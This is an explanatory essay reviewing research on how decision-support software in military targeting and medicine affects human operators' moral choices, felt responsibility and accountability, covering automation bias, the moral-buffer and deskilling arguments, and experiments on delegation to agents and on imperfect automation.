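# How automation changes the moral decisions of human operators

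## What the operator decides and where automation enters

Soldiers, drone crews and doctors now make some of their most serious decisions with the help of software. The software finds a target or a tumour, ranks the options and sometimes recommends one. A person, called the operator, then makes or approves the decision. Psychologists, engineers and military ethicists want to know whether this help changes what operators choose, whether it makes them feel less responsible for the result, and who gets blamed for an unintended death.

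A drone operator might watch video from an aircraft a continent away while software draws a box round a man near a family's house, labels him a fighter and recommends a strike. *Change in Human (Moral) Decision-Making and Performance with Intelligent Machines* (Prével, Salatino and Lo Bue, 2023), a review of the field, describes a similar case in which neither striking nor holding fire is safe. A strike may hit the wrong man or kill bystanders, but holding fire may leave an enemy free to attack later and kill civilians.

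Distance and automation both separate this operator from that man, and they are easy to confuse. Remote control alone leaves the whole decision to the operator. A remote pilot who searches the video unaided and decides alone does the same thinking as a pilot overhead, at less risk. The box and the label are information automation, which detects, labels or analyses what is there without recommending an action. The recommendation is decision automation. Software of either kind is a decision support system so long as it leaves the final choice to a person. Distance and decision support can occur separately, since an artillery officer within sight of the target can have such a system and a drone crew can work without one. A crew that has both is a poor test of the effect of either, because any difference in its behaviour could come from one or the other.

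Weapons that select their own targets fall outside the question, since no operator decides whom they hit. The US Defense Department defines these as systems that, once active, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator" (Congressional Research Service, 2026). This definition depends much more on the operator's role than on how advanced the technology is. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) similarly holds that an air-defence system running on simple rules can be an autonomous weapon, while an AI program that feeds information to a weapon does not make it one if a human decides. An autonomous weapon that misidentifies someone can kill him with no further human input, whereas a decision support system's mistake leads to harm only if a person acts on it (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support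 Systems in Military Targeting*).

In practice the border is blurry. US rules let a semi-autonomous weapon engage "specific target groups" that an operator has selected, but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* points out that it is unclear how the Pentagon interprets that phrase. An operator might choose the group and leave the software to pick out its members. Blanchard and Bruun worry about the opposite case, in which a person formally decides but has come to approve recommendations passively. They also note that decision support enters well before anyone fires, when planners set objectives and draw up target lists. Other people, using other software, may therefore have already chosen the man a drone operator is looking at.

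### The four stages of automation

The usual way to describe where a machine enters a task comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000). They divide the work into acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The choice matters to them because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

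Acquiring information means detecting what is there. In one experiment that Prével and colleagues describe, people flew a simulated drone and searched for hidden military targets such as tanks. They found more targets when the system laid a reticle over each one it had detected. Software that marks suspicious spots on a mammogram does the same for radiologists. Analysis combines the information into an estimate. In a simulated naval air-defence task, a program continuously rated how threatening each aircraft was and made the dangerous ones stand out, which sped up people's responses to them. In medicine, a program called DXplain turns a patient's findings into a ranked list of possible diagnoses, and first-year medical students diagnosed more cases correctly with it.

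At the deciding stage, automation proposes an action. Participants in a simulated battle received suggestions about which of their units should engage which enemy, and physicians receive suggestions about which drug to prescribe. At the acting stage, automation carries out the action, as when an air-defence system fires at an incoming missile or an implanted defibrillator shocks a failing heart.

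For moral decisions, the step from analysis to deciding matters most. An operator who gets an analysis still has to look at a tidied-up version of the scene, while one who gets a recommendation can look at that alone. Prével and colleagues think this explains why people seem to over-rely more on automation that recommends decisions than on automation that analyses information. But the step can be small. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2023) had 31 Belgian military cadets play drone operators whose attacks risked killing allied soldiers (not civilians). The information aid was a coloured scale that ran from yellow to red as the expected losses from an attack rose. The decision aid highlighted "yes" or "no" based on the same expected losses, so it added little to what a deep red bar already showed.

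The scheme may also apply less well outside the laboratory. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study automation in industrial settings, agree with a fellow researcher that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The stages are safest used to describe what the machine contributed, since they don't predict what the operator will do with it.

### Automation bias, and the decisions it leaves out

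Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of searching and judging for oneself, even when the output is wrong. The psychologist Linda Skitka, who studied it with Kathleen Mosier of NASA's Ames Research Center, distinguishes two kinds of error. An omission error happens when people miss something because the machine did not flag it. For example, an operator doesn't see a child in a courtyard because the software drew no box around her. A commission error happens when people act on the machine's output without checking it, or despite other evidence in front of them. For example, the software labels a farmer a fighter, and the operator fires although the video shows him with a hoe.

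*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students using an automated aid missed events it didn't report and followed its wrong instructions. Eighty students did a simulated flying task in which they tracked a target, watched gauges and reported waypoints on a map. Half had an aid that prompted them about events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always right. On six of the hundred events, the aid gave no prompt. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On another six events, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed an average of 3.92 of these wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

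Participants with the automated aid underestimated its accuracy but went along with it anyway. They guessed afterwards that it was right about 81 or 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94. They also did better overall than the group without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of a hundred against 83.68. The participants were undergraduates earning course credit with nothing at stake, so their error rates shouldn't be applied to a cockpit or a hospital ward. But the experiment does establish that an aid can improve average performance while making people markedly worse when it fails. Whether the overall improvement justifies using the aid depends on how serious the consequences of those failures are.

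Every event in that experiment had a right answer, and the gauges showed it, so a wrong response was an accuracy error. Mistaking a civilian for a fighter is the same kind of error, because the man is one or the other and better information would settle which. But an operator who decides how many other people in a house may be put at risk to kill a fighter is making a moral decision. Values conflict in that decision, and two operators with perfect information could still disagree.

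Most research on automation measures only accuracy, partly because experimenters who set the correct answers in advance can easily count errors. Much of the early work also came out of aviation, where the problem was crashes. Researchers who did study morality mostly had a different question in mind. Prével and colleagues observe that research on moral dilemmas and autonomous systems has largely been about which rules to build into the machine. Even the studies of mammography and prescribing, where a mistake can kill, did not look at choices between conflicting values.

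We therefore can't infer from automation bias alone whether operators would defer to software on moral judgments. An operator who trusts software to identify a tank might refuse to let it decide that harming three bystanders is acceptable. It is also reasonable to guess that operators would defer more readily on moral judgments than on factual ones, because no instrument reading could ever show the moral advice to be wrong.

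Testing them requires a measurable outcome, and choosing one involves a moral assumption. Salatino and colleagues told their cadets that sparing an enemy would cost five allied lives, while attacking would put ten, twenty or thirty allies at risk, each with a probability of death between 0.1 and 0.5. The expected loss from an attack is the number at risk multiplied by the probability. With ten allies at 0.3, the expected loss is three, so attacking loses fewer lives. With twenty at 0.4, it is eight, so holding fire loses fewer. The researchers called the choice with the lower expected loss "utilitarian". This measure is clear, but a cadet who refuses to kill comrades by his own hand, even to save more of them, scores badly on it without having misunderstood anything.

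### Agency, felt responsibility and accountability

Much of the worry about automation concerns what operators feel about a decision, and researchers measure several things under that heading. One is the sense of agency, the experience of causing an outcome through one's own action. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* illustrates it with a soldier in a firing squad, who knows whether he pulled the trigger but may not know whether his bullet hit the prisoner or whether his rifle held the customary blank.

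People may give flattering answers when asked about this directly, so psychologists often use an indirect measure called intentional binding. A person presses a key, hears a tone after a short delay, and estimates the length of the delay. People tend to judge the delay shorter when they acted voluntarily than when something moved their hand, so researchers interpret a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger sense of agency. The Belgian cadets confirmed each decision with a key press, heard a tone 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds later, and marked their estimate on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

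Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, applied the method to automation. Thirteen people at a French aerospace laboratory supervised a simulated aircraft and steered it around other traffic. At the lowest automation setting, they chose the new heading, dialled it in and engaged it. Each higher setting automated one more of these steps, until at the highest the participants only watched. With each increase in automation, they estimated a longer delay and gave lower ratings of how far they had caused the manoeuvre.

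That agreement has not held up in every study. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) tested 78 people and found no significant correlation between binding and ratings of agency. Other critics doubt that binding has much to do with intention. *On the Role of Interoception in Body and Object Perception* cites experiments that produced comparable binding without intended action, and *Arousal, interindividual differences and temporal binding* cites work linking the effect to perceived causation. In *My avatar moves with me, so I am the one acting*, a virtual-reality experiment from 2026, the effect reversed at the longer delays.

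In the 2023 cadet study, more help from the machine didn't change the interval estimates. This doesn't necessarily contradict Berberian's result, because the cadets always made the final choice themselves, while his participants gradually lost theirs. But the estimates also suggested less agency in the morally hard trials than in the easy ones, whereas *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) used a related task and found more agency in the hard trials. Because the measure moved in opposite directions in two such similar experiments, it can't support a strong conclusion about conscience.

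Felt responsibility is simpler to measure, because researchers ask people to rate how responsible they are. On a scale from −100 to 100, the cadets in the 2023 study averaged 84 without the machine's analysis or advice, 72 with the coloured scale and 59 with a recommendation. People may adjust their ratings to look good. Felt responsibility also differs from agency, since the soldier in the firing squad can be certain that he fired and still feel that the responsibility lies with the officer who gave the order.

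Accountability means being answerable to others, with possible blame or punishment. It depends on law and institutions rather than on what the operator feels, so an operator whose felt responsibility drops from 84 to 59 is as accountable as before. In a 2025 submission to the United Nations, the ICRC insists that the people who plan, decide on or carry out attacks must judge whether the attacks are lawful, and remain accountable for that judgement whatever tools they use.

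Being held accountable and feeling accountable can affect behaviour differently. In simulated flights run by Mosier, Skitka and Heers, making pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, though, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable.

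### Three views of what automation does

One view is that automation weakens moral judgement because operators defer to the machine, feel that the decision is less their own, and may come to treat killing as a task on a screen. The engineer Mary Cummings calls the distance that an interface creates a "moral buffer". A more hopeful view is that automation can improve moral decisions by giving operators a clearer picture of who will be hurt and steadier advice than they would give themselves. A third view is that neither effect is inherent in automation. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions* (Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, 2026) states that design choices and communication can strengthen or undermine human agency.

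A person can hold parts of all three, and think that today's targeting software does harm which better software would not. The disagreement is easier to handle as a set of questions of fact:

- When values conflict, does a machine's advice change what operators choose?
- Do operators notice wrong advice, and what makes them check?
- Do people feel less responsible when a machine helps, and do those who feel less responsible behave worse? The pessimistic view needs both halves.
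- Does distance make killing easier, apart from any advice?
- After an assisted decision does harm, do other people blame the machine and its makers, or the operator who had the last word?
- Do the answers change when designers alter the timing, wording or reliability of the advice? If they stay the same under every design, the view that design decides is wrong.

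## The view that automation weakens moral judgement

People who hold this view worry mainly about how automation affects the person using it, and most of that worry would remain even if the software made no mistakes. Mary Cummings argues that an interface can make operators feel that the harm is not their doing. The philosopher Shannon Vallor argues that soldiers will lose moral judgement they no longer practise. The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that AI targeting systems leave operators little room to judge. Experiments could test all of these claims, but so far the view's defenders have argued mostly by analogy.

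### Cummings's moral buffer

Cummings (2006) argues in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that any interface to a system that can hurt people may let its users distance themselves morally from what they do with it. She was developing an idea from her earlier paper, *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design* (2004).

The interface first distances the operator from the harm, emotionally as well as physically. Cummings had in mind missiles that could fly over 1,000 miles and that an operator could retarget within minutes. The operator then comes to see the computer as a legitimate authority on what to do. Since the computer seems to be in charge, he feels less like the person who made the decision, so he stops holding himself accountable for it, although his legal accountability hasn't changed.

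Cummings's example of a bad interface is a military mission-planning program whose help feature was a happy dog. She thought such a cheerful picture could detach planners from the fact that they were arranging people's deaths, and she rejected the defence that it might relieve their stress. She didn't test whether planners who had the dog accepted more civilian deaths than planners who didn't. That experiment would be easy to run, and it would be surprising if the dog alone made much difference.

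APACHE, a hospital program that estimates when further treatment would be futile, is a better example because it informs a decision about a particular patient. Its designers meant it only to advise doctors. Cummings imagines that overworked staff who have often seen it proved right might start to treat its output as the default, and could then tell themselves that the computer had decided to turn off the life support. She presents this as a possibility and doesn't report a case of it.

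She does cite some data, but they support claims close to hers instead of the claims themselves:

- On authority, she cites research in which airline pilots asked of their automation, "What is it doing?" This suggests that they saw it as an agent. But a pilot who asks that question is puzzled by the machine, which is different from deferring to it.
- On the sense of agency, she cites interviews with 29 male computer science students, who held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors. They were giving opinions about blame and had not harmed anyone with a computer's help.
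- On accountability, she cites a simulated flying experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick. People who had to justify their performance made fewer omission and commission errors. This suggests that adding accountability can help (though it made no significant difference to Mosier's pilots), but not that computers take it away.

The theory predicts that operators who get a recommendation will follow it and feel less responsible, and that feeling less responsible will lead them to accept harm they would otherwise have refused. The Belgian cadets' lower ratings fit the prediction that operators feel less responsible, but they don't show whether the other predictions are correct.

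Cummings also suggests that the computer works like an extra member of a group. People tend to feel less responsible for a task they share, and an operator may share a task with the machine as well as with colleagues. She therefore recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision.

### What Milgram and Bandura add

Cummings relies on Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s as evidence for the effect of distance. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he made a mistake in a memory test. The man was secretly working with the experimenter. By Cummings's account, 70 per cent of volunteers refused when they could see him, compared with 35 per cent when he was remote and out of contact. This large difference came from hiding the victim, though, and no computer advised the volunteers. A drone's camera might instead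 show an operator far more of the victim than a bomber pilot sees.

The psychologist Albert Bandura (2002) argues in *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* that people usually refrain from doing harm because they expect to condemn themselves afterwards. People with ordinary moral standards can still do harm if they switch off this restraint, for example by using sanitised words for killing, ignoring its results, or shifting responsibility to an authority. He calls this moral disengagement. Cummings thinks a moral buffer makes it easier, since an interface can hide the results and provide something to shift responsibility to.

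The weakest part of her argument is the idea that a computer can play the part of Milgram's experimenter. He was a person who gave orders and said he took full responsibility for the consequences. Bandura adds that people were more willing to hurt someone on command when the authority was closer and more legitimate. Software can't take responsibility, and an operator who ignores it doesn't have to face it afterwards. He may follow its advice just because he thinks it is accurate. That could be automation bias, but it isn't obedience, because an operator who believes a program has correctly identified a fighter doesn't necessarily feel that it has given him permission to kill.

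The authority that matters may instead be the commander who told the operator to use the software. Bandura (2017) applied his theory to drones in *Disengaging morality from robotic war* and found that people disown responsibility for civilian deaths mainly within chains of command, where lower officials pass decisions upwards. If he is right, redesigning the screen would leave much of the problem in place. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving three groups of operators identical recommendations, attributed to software, to an officer, or to software with an officer's endorsement.

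Bandura also cites a 1970 experiment in which even a strong sense of personal responsibility did little to restrain people who couldn't see the harm they were doing. Felt responsibility may therefore matter less than Cummings's account of the moral buffer requires. An operator could feel entirely responsible and fire anyway because the victim is out of sight.

In *Drone crews and moral engagement*, Lee (2017) replied to Bandura after watching drone crews at work and interviewing 72 members of Britain's Reaper drone community. Lee reported that crews had regularly refused shots that might kill civilians. Bandura (2017) answered in *Moral disengagement revisited* that people can be morally engaged in a mission while disengaging from the killing it requires. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test, because evidence that a crew is conscientious no longer counts against it. Refused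 shots should still count against it, since they are decisions about the killing itself.

Cummings herself later came to doubt the value of an operator's control at the moment of firing. In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Technology and Society, 2019), she argues that people under time pressure make too many errors for this control to be meaningful. She would rather have people certify targets and weapons in advance. She also thinks that militaries would be obliged to use autonomous weapons if they ever proved better than humans at dynamic targeting, which she calls a very high bar. Her argument is compatible with the moral buffer, but it means that the harm the buffer does depends on how well operators would have judged without it.

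### Moral judgement as a skill that needs practice

Unlike a moral buffer, which affects a single decision, moral deskilling would happen over a career. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) starts from Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues through practice. Someone becomes honest by repeatedly telling the truth, at first by following an honest person's example, and gradually learns whom to tell, when and how much. Soldiers learn to use force ethically by making decisions about force. This skill isn't enough for virtue, because a skilled person may act badly or for the wrong reasons, but without it even a well-meaning soldier will go wrong. Soldiers lose this practice when machines make the decisions. Vallor borrows the word "deskilling" from studies of machinists whose craft lost its value when factories automated their tools.

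She doesn't think that having a human approve the machine's decisions solves the problem. Approving takes a narrower set of skills than deciding, particularly if the supervisor has a fraction of a second to respond while watching dozens of drones. A supervisor also needs experience of making such decisions to know when to overrule one, and once machines routinely make them, new supervisors can't get that experience. The damage might therefore take years to appear, since the first supervisors would have developed their judgement before the machines arrived.

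Most of Vallor's examples are autonomous weapons, but one is a decision support system. Researchers at West Point, the US military academy, developed an algorithm that ranks the members of a terrorist network as targets, and it tends to rank mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. Vallor suggests that if officers relied on such programs to choose targets and to decide whether killing or capturing them was more ethical, they might become technicians who pass the answers down the chain of command. She would regret this even if the answers were better than the officers' own, because she thinks moral skill is valuable in itself and is part of what separates soldiers from mercenaries.

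Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, apply the argument to the officers they teach in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*. They are concerned with what Aristotle called *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation and choose well. They point out that officers form habits whether or not they exercise their own judgement, so an officer who defers to a machine every day is practising deference. They also think that an officer who routinely ignores helpful tools may lack prudence, and want officers to train both with and without AI, partly because commanders will sometimes lose access to it.

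The clearest test of moral deskilling would be to take the automated recommendations away. If deskilling is real, officers who have relied on them for years should judge worse without them than equally experienced officers who decided for themselves, and the gap should grow with years of use. Researchers could check whether an officer notices a school next to a target, can give reasons for a decision, and decides the same way when the case comes up again.

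Neither Vallor nor Ringquist and Thompson offer measurements of this kind. Vallor calls it "an empirical question" whether a particular technology deskills anyone. Ringquist and Thompson describe Israel's use of AI targeting in Gaza as an example of speed, but explicitly decline to say whether it deskilled the leaders involved.

Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, extends Vallor's argument with the psychologist Herbert Kelman's account of massacres. Kelman held that people lose their restraint when an authority approves the killing, routine leaves few occasions to question it, and the victims no longer seem human. Güneysu expects soldiers to obey a successful weapon system as they would a seasoned veteran. He sees early signs of moral deskilling among Israeli soldiers who ridiculed the dead and filmed themselves demolishing buildings,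 although these soldiers may never have used targeting software. He also blames the army's culture and its technological superiority, and says more research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanization is due to AI.

Critics have said that the evidence for deskilling in the military is speculative. Güneysu replies that researchers have documented it in civilian work such as nursing, so we should expect it among soldiers too. Engineers similarly worry that pilots may get worse at flying by hand if the autopilot does most of the flying. But manual flying is a poor model for moral judgement, because pilots have few chances to practise it outside an aircraft and their instruments quickly show them their mistakes. Drone operators continue to make moral decisions at home and at work, which might maintain their judgement, but they may never find out that they decided badly. Moral judgement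 might therefore decline more slowly than flying skill, and its decline might be harder to detect.

In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) argues that Vallor underestimates the moral habits soldiers bring from civilian life. Vallor's model of military virtue is Hugh Thompson, the helicopter pilot who landed between fleeing villagers and advancing American troops during the My Lai massacre in 1968. Hovd points out that Thompson had been a boy scout and an active churchgoer, and that his family in Georgia denounced racism. Ordinary soldiers see too little combat to form moral habits from it alone, so their training has to build on habits they already have.

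Hovd also retells a story from the former US Army Ranger Paul Scharre. In Afghanistan in 2004, a girl of about five or six scouted Scharre's sniper team for the Taliban while pretending to herd goats. She was technically a lawful target, but nobody on the team suggested shooting her. They probably hadn't learned this from practice with similar cases.

The objection is strong for a decision like that one, but weaker for deciding how many bystanders' lives a particular target is worth, since civilian life offers no practice at this. Automation could plausibly erode this professional judgement while leaving a soldier's general sense of right and wrong intact. Hovd thinks the danger is more likely to be to institutions, because new technology changes what a military organisation can do.

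Rebera and Wood (2025) cite the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine as evidence that the martial virtues have survived new technology. This is better evidence about the effects of distance than about deskilling, because a pilot who chooses his own targets still gets the practice that Vallor fears soldiers will lose.

As a remedy, Vallor prefers to automate only where human judgement is consistently and gravely inadequate. Elsewhere, AI could show soldiers the morally important features of a battlefield or give them feedback on their past decisions. She is much more comfortable with information automation than with decision automation. She doubts that war games and simulators could replace real decisions, because they lack the same moral gravity.

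### Schwarz on what the operator can consider

Cummings and Vallor describe operators who could judge well under better conditions. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, doubts that operators of AI-enabled weapons can judge at all. Meaningful human control requires people to understand and influence a system enough to be responsible for what it does. Schwarz thinks this requirement wrongly treats the system as a neutral, passive tool. In her view, the operator is one component of the system, and the others shape what he notices and how he reasons.

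One of Schwarz's examples is ATLAS, a US Army project to help the crews of ground vehicles acquire, identify and engage targets three times faster than they can manually. The software gives the operator a list of "objects of interest" to choose from, and the operator decides whether to fire. But he may never think about anything the software left off the list. A list of possible targets also doesn't encourage him to consider mercy, which Schwarz regards as a distinctly human part of moral decisions in war.

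Schwarz argues that responsibility requires adequate knowledge and a decision process that is the person's own, and that automated systems undermine both. Speed pushes people from deliberate reasoning into automatic reasoning, which tends to ignore doubt and missing evidence. Operators also can't tell what a recommendation is based on. She cites an image classifier that distinguished wolves from dogs by the snow in the background, so it could give the right answer for a reason unrelated to the animal. Operators who get a doubtful order from a commander know something about that person's experience and prejudices and may have grounds to challenge the order, but they seldom know as much about the software.

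Schwarz expects people's capacity for moral judgement to atrophy over time, and the subtitle of her *Silicon Valley Goes to War* refers to "the De-Skilled Moral Agent". Training might help, but frequent software updates can leave operators with an outdated idea of how the system behaves.

Her evidence comes from other studies and is somewhat indirect. The research on automation bias concerns factual errors, not moral ones. She also cites an "influential 2017 study" in which military personnel attributed a mind to autonomous weapons. The study was a master's thesis, and someone can think that a machine has a mind without trusting its moral judgement.

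Her argument suggests a good experiment, which would compare operators who get a list with operators who search the same scene themselves. If she is right, those who get the list should mention fewer alternatives and fewer reasons to hold fire. This should be true even when both groups make the same choice, so counting strikes would not reveal the difference. The experiment should also vary how much time operators have. If speed is the problem, a few extra minutes should lead them to consider more. If the list itself narrows their thinking, extra time won't help much, and even a planner with a week to decide would be affected.

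Wood (2025), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, disagrees with Schwarz's pessimism and argues that people can use such systems to extend their own will while keeping control and responsibility. Schwarz's case looks weaker for a program that an operator has time to question than for one that gives him seconds to pick from a list. Human organisations also restrict what people consider. Vallor concedes that legalistic templates and decision trees could dull soldiers' judgement without any computer. An artillery crew using a staff officer's target list may also not think about what he left out, though they can ask him why a target is on it.

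## The views that automation can help, and that design decides

Cummings, Vallor and Schwarz mostly worry about what an operator loses by relying on a machine. People who are more hopeful about automation start by pointing out that soldiers often judge badly without it.

### Arkin's case for a machine that objects

The roboticist Ronald Arkin makes the best-known case for the hopeful view in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He argues that soldiers do many of the worst things in war out of fear, anger or haste. He cites a 2006 US Army survey of soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which those with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreating civilians as those with low levels. A machine would not take revenge for dead friends. It also doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until it is sure whom it is facing, while a frightened soldier may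 shoot too soon.

Arkin adds that people under stress tend to fit new evidence to the story they already believe. He cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. The crew believed a fighter was descending towards them, although the ship's system showed the aircraft climbing. The example supports his point, but it also shows that correct information from a machine isn't always enough to prevent a mistake. The crew might have needed a machine that warned them they were about to make one.

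Most of Arkin's book is about robots that fire by themselves, but part of his design could help a human operator. His "ethical governor" checks a proposed attack against the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and blocks the attack if it violates either. A decision support system could run the same check and warn the operator that a strike looks unlawful, but leave the decision to him.

Such an adviser would be most useful where the law sets clear rules, such as a ban on bombing listed hospitals. It would be less useful for deciding whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, since that is a moral decision, and lacking emotions doesn't make a machine better at those. An angry operator could also ignore the warning. A drone operator thousands of miles away is in no danger, so distance has already removed one of the fears that Arkin wants machines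 to remove.

Cummings's Technology and Society article describes two accidents, one in which a machine's advice might have helped and one in which it wouldn't have. In the first, in 1994, American fighter pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two US Army helicopters for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. Someone on a radar aircraft had cleared the helicopters to enter the zone, but the controller on the same aircraft who was talking to the fighter pilots didn't know. Software that passed on the clearance could plausibly have prevented the shootdown.

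In 1999, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists. The intended target was a warehouse about 500 yards away. The CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates, partly because of faulty maps, and the reviewers hadn't noticed. Nobody had acted in fear or haste, and an automated adviser working from the same maps would have approved the strike.

Armed forces tend to claim, more modestly than Arkin, that better information will spare civilians. In a 2018 paper for the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, the US government argued that new software could help commanders know where civilians are and predict what a strike will do. It also expected soldiers to have less need to fire immediately in self-defence. None of this requires anyone's moral judgement to improve. An operator who correctly identifies a man as a farmer can spare him without thinking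 any harder about the value of a farmer's life.

But even if each strike kills fewer civilians, total deaths may not fall, because commanders who trust their targeting may order more strikes. Cummings similarly concedes that very accurate weapons could make governments less inclined to try diplomacy.

### Fairness when people act through a program

Some experiments suggest that people can behave better when they act through a machine. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (2018), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch recruited Americans online to play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide something valuable and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Participants also played a variant in which a refusal leaves only the person who refuses with nothing.

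In the first experiment, 197 people each decided how many of 20 lottery tickets to offer. Those who programmed a computer agent to act for them offered an average of 7.22 tickets, compared with 6.39 for those who played directly. The difference was less than one ticket and only just reached statistical significance.

The second experiment found a larger effect. In it, 198 people faced an offer of two or three tickets out of 20. People who played directly accepted 62 per cent of the time, while those who programmed an agent accepted 39 per cent of the time. The researchers counted refusing as fair behaviour because they saw it as upholding a norm of equal shares.

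Their third experiment, with 300 people, tested why this happened. Some participants had no agent and stated in advance which offers they would accept. They accepted 46 per cent of the unfair offers, almost the same as people with an agent (45 per cent) and well below people who played directly (60 per cent). So the effect seems to have come from deciding beforehand, not from the machine. A commander could do the same with pen and paper, by writing down how many bystanders he would put at risk for each kind of target.

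In a final experiment, 96 people tried to sell mobile phones to a buyer who made one stingy offer after another. Only 23 per cent of those who negotiated through an agent reached a deal, compared with 44 per cent of those who negotiated directly. Those who used an agent also made higher final demands (484 points out of a possible 760, compared with 307). De Melo and colleagues interpret this as resistance to an unfair partner, but it could equally be hard bargaining.

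These results still don't fit easily with a simple version of the moral buffer. In the second experiment, people who used an agent felt more distant from the other player, yet held more firmly to the norm of fairness. But in the first experiment, people offered less when an agent represented the other player (6.34 tickets) than when they faced the person directly (7.27). An agent's effect may therefore depend on which player it represents.

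The same researchers found a similar effect with self-driving cars in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (2019). Their experiments involved 1,225 volunteers, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* reports that people were more likely to give up the comfort of air conditioning to save energy when they programmed a car than when they drove it. The researchers had expected the opposite. They think programming makes a short-term selfish reward stand out less.

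*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports an experiment in which groups facing a shared risk also cooperated more when their members delegated to artificial agents. The benefit was smaller when people and agents played in the same group.

Prével and colleagues contrast de Melo's findings with work by a group in Israel whose participants designed less cooperative agents. The earliest report of that work is *Understanding How People Design Trading Agents over Time*, by Manisterski, Lin and Kraus (2008), who asked 32 computer science graduate students to write agents for a trading game. Two agents agreed to swap resources they needed, and each then chose whether to send what it had promised. The agents played four tournaments, and the students could revise them after each one. The students' course grades depended on their own agents'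 scores.

The agents broke more and more agreements. In one version of the game, one player already had everything it needed, while the other depended on it for two resources. The proportion of dependent agents that got what they needed fell from 55 per cent in the first tournament to 30 per cent in the second. The students hadn't made their agents bargain harder, and some had softened them. Some agents cheated partners who had kept their agreements, and others broke agreements to protect themselves from cheats. Average scores fell, although most students had been trying to raise them.

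This doesn't strictly contradict de Melo, because Manisterski and colleagues had no group that played in person, and people who play such games directly often become less cooperative with repetition too. The two sets of experiments may also describe different stages of the same process. Someone who has to plan for every case may start from a general rule about fairness, then drop it after seeing opponents profit from cheating. If so, military software is closer to the trading tournaments, because its developers revise it as the enemy adapts.

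These participants told their agents what to do and received no advice from a machine, which is the reverse of a drone operator's position when software recommends a strike. The experiments give some support to setting rules in advance, but they provide little evidence on whether a recommendation improves a decision someone is making now.

### Rovira's battlefield and the cost of wrong advice

Those who think that design decides the outcome can point to a more relevant experiment. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (2007), Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman had people look at a map of a simulated battlefield, pick out the most dangerous enemy unit and choose a friendly unit to attack it. They compared four kinds of aid:

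- Information automation listed the possible pairings of enemy and friendly units, with facts such as the distance between them, and left the choice to the participant.
- Low decision automation ranked all the possible pairings from best to worst.
- Medium decision automation gave the three best pairings.
- High decision automation gave only the best one.

The decision aids were right either 80 or 60 per cent of the time. Raja Parasuraman, one of the three researchers, summarises the results in Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*. When the advice was right, all the aids improved accuracy. Decision automation helped more than information automation, and it helped most when it gave a single answer. It also made people faster.

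When the advice was wrong, accuracy fell sharply with all three kinds of decision automation, but not with information automation. An earlier air-defence experiment by Crocoll and Coury (1990) had found the same pattern. Imperfect automation reduced participants' performance more when it recommended how to identify a target than when it only gave information about the target's status.

An average can hide the errors that wrong recommendations cause, as in Skitka's flying task. Suppose an aid is right on a proportion *r* of trials, and operators choose correctly on a proportion *a* of the trials where it is right and *b* of the trials where it is wrong. Their overall accuracy is *ra* + (1 − *r*)*b*. As an invented example, let *r* be 0.8. If operators with a recommendation score 0.95 when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, their overall accuracy is 0.86. If operators with only the facts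 score 0.84 on both kinds of trial, they do slightly worse overall, even though they get only about a sixth of the wrong-advice trials wrong instead of half. The formula also gives every error the same weight, whether the operator misses a tank or bombs a family.

Wrong advice also did more damage when the aid was right 80 per cent of the time than when it was right 60 per cent. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo think this is because people see so few mistakes from a reliable aid that they stop checking it. More accurate software will make fewer mistakes, but it may also make operators worse at catching the ones that remain.

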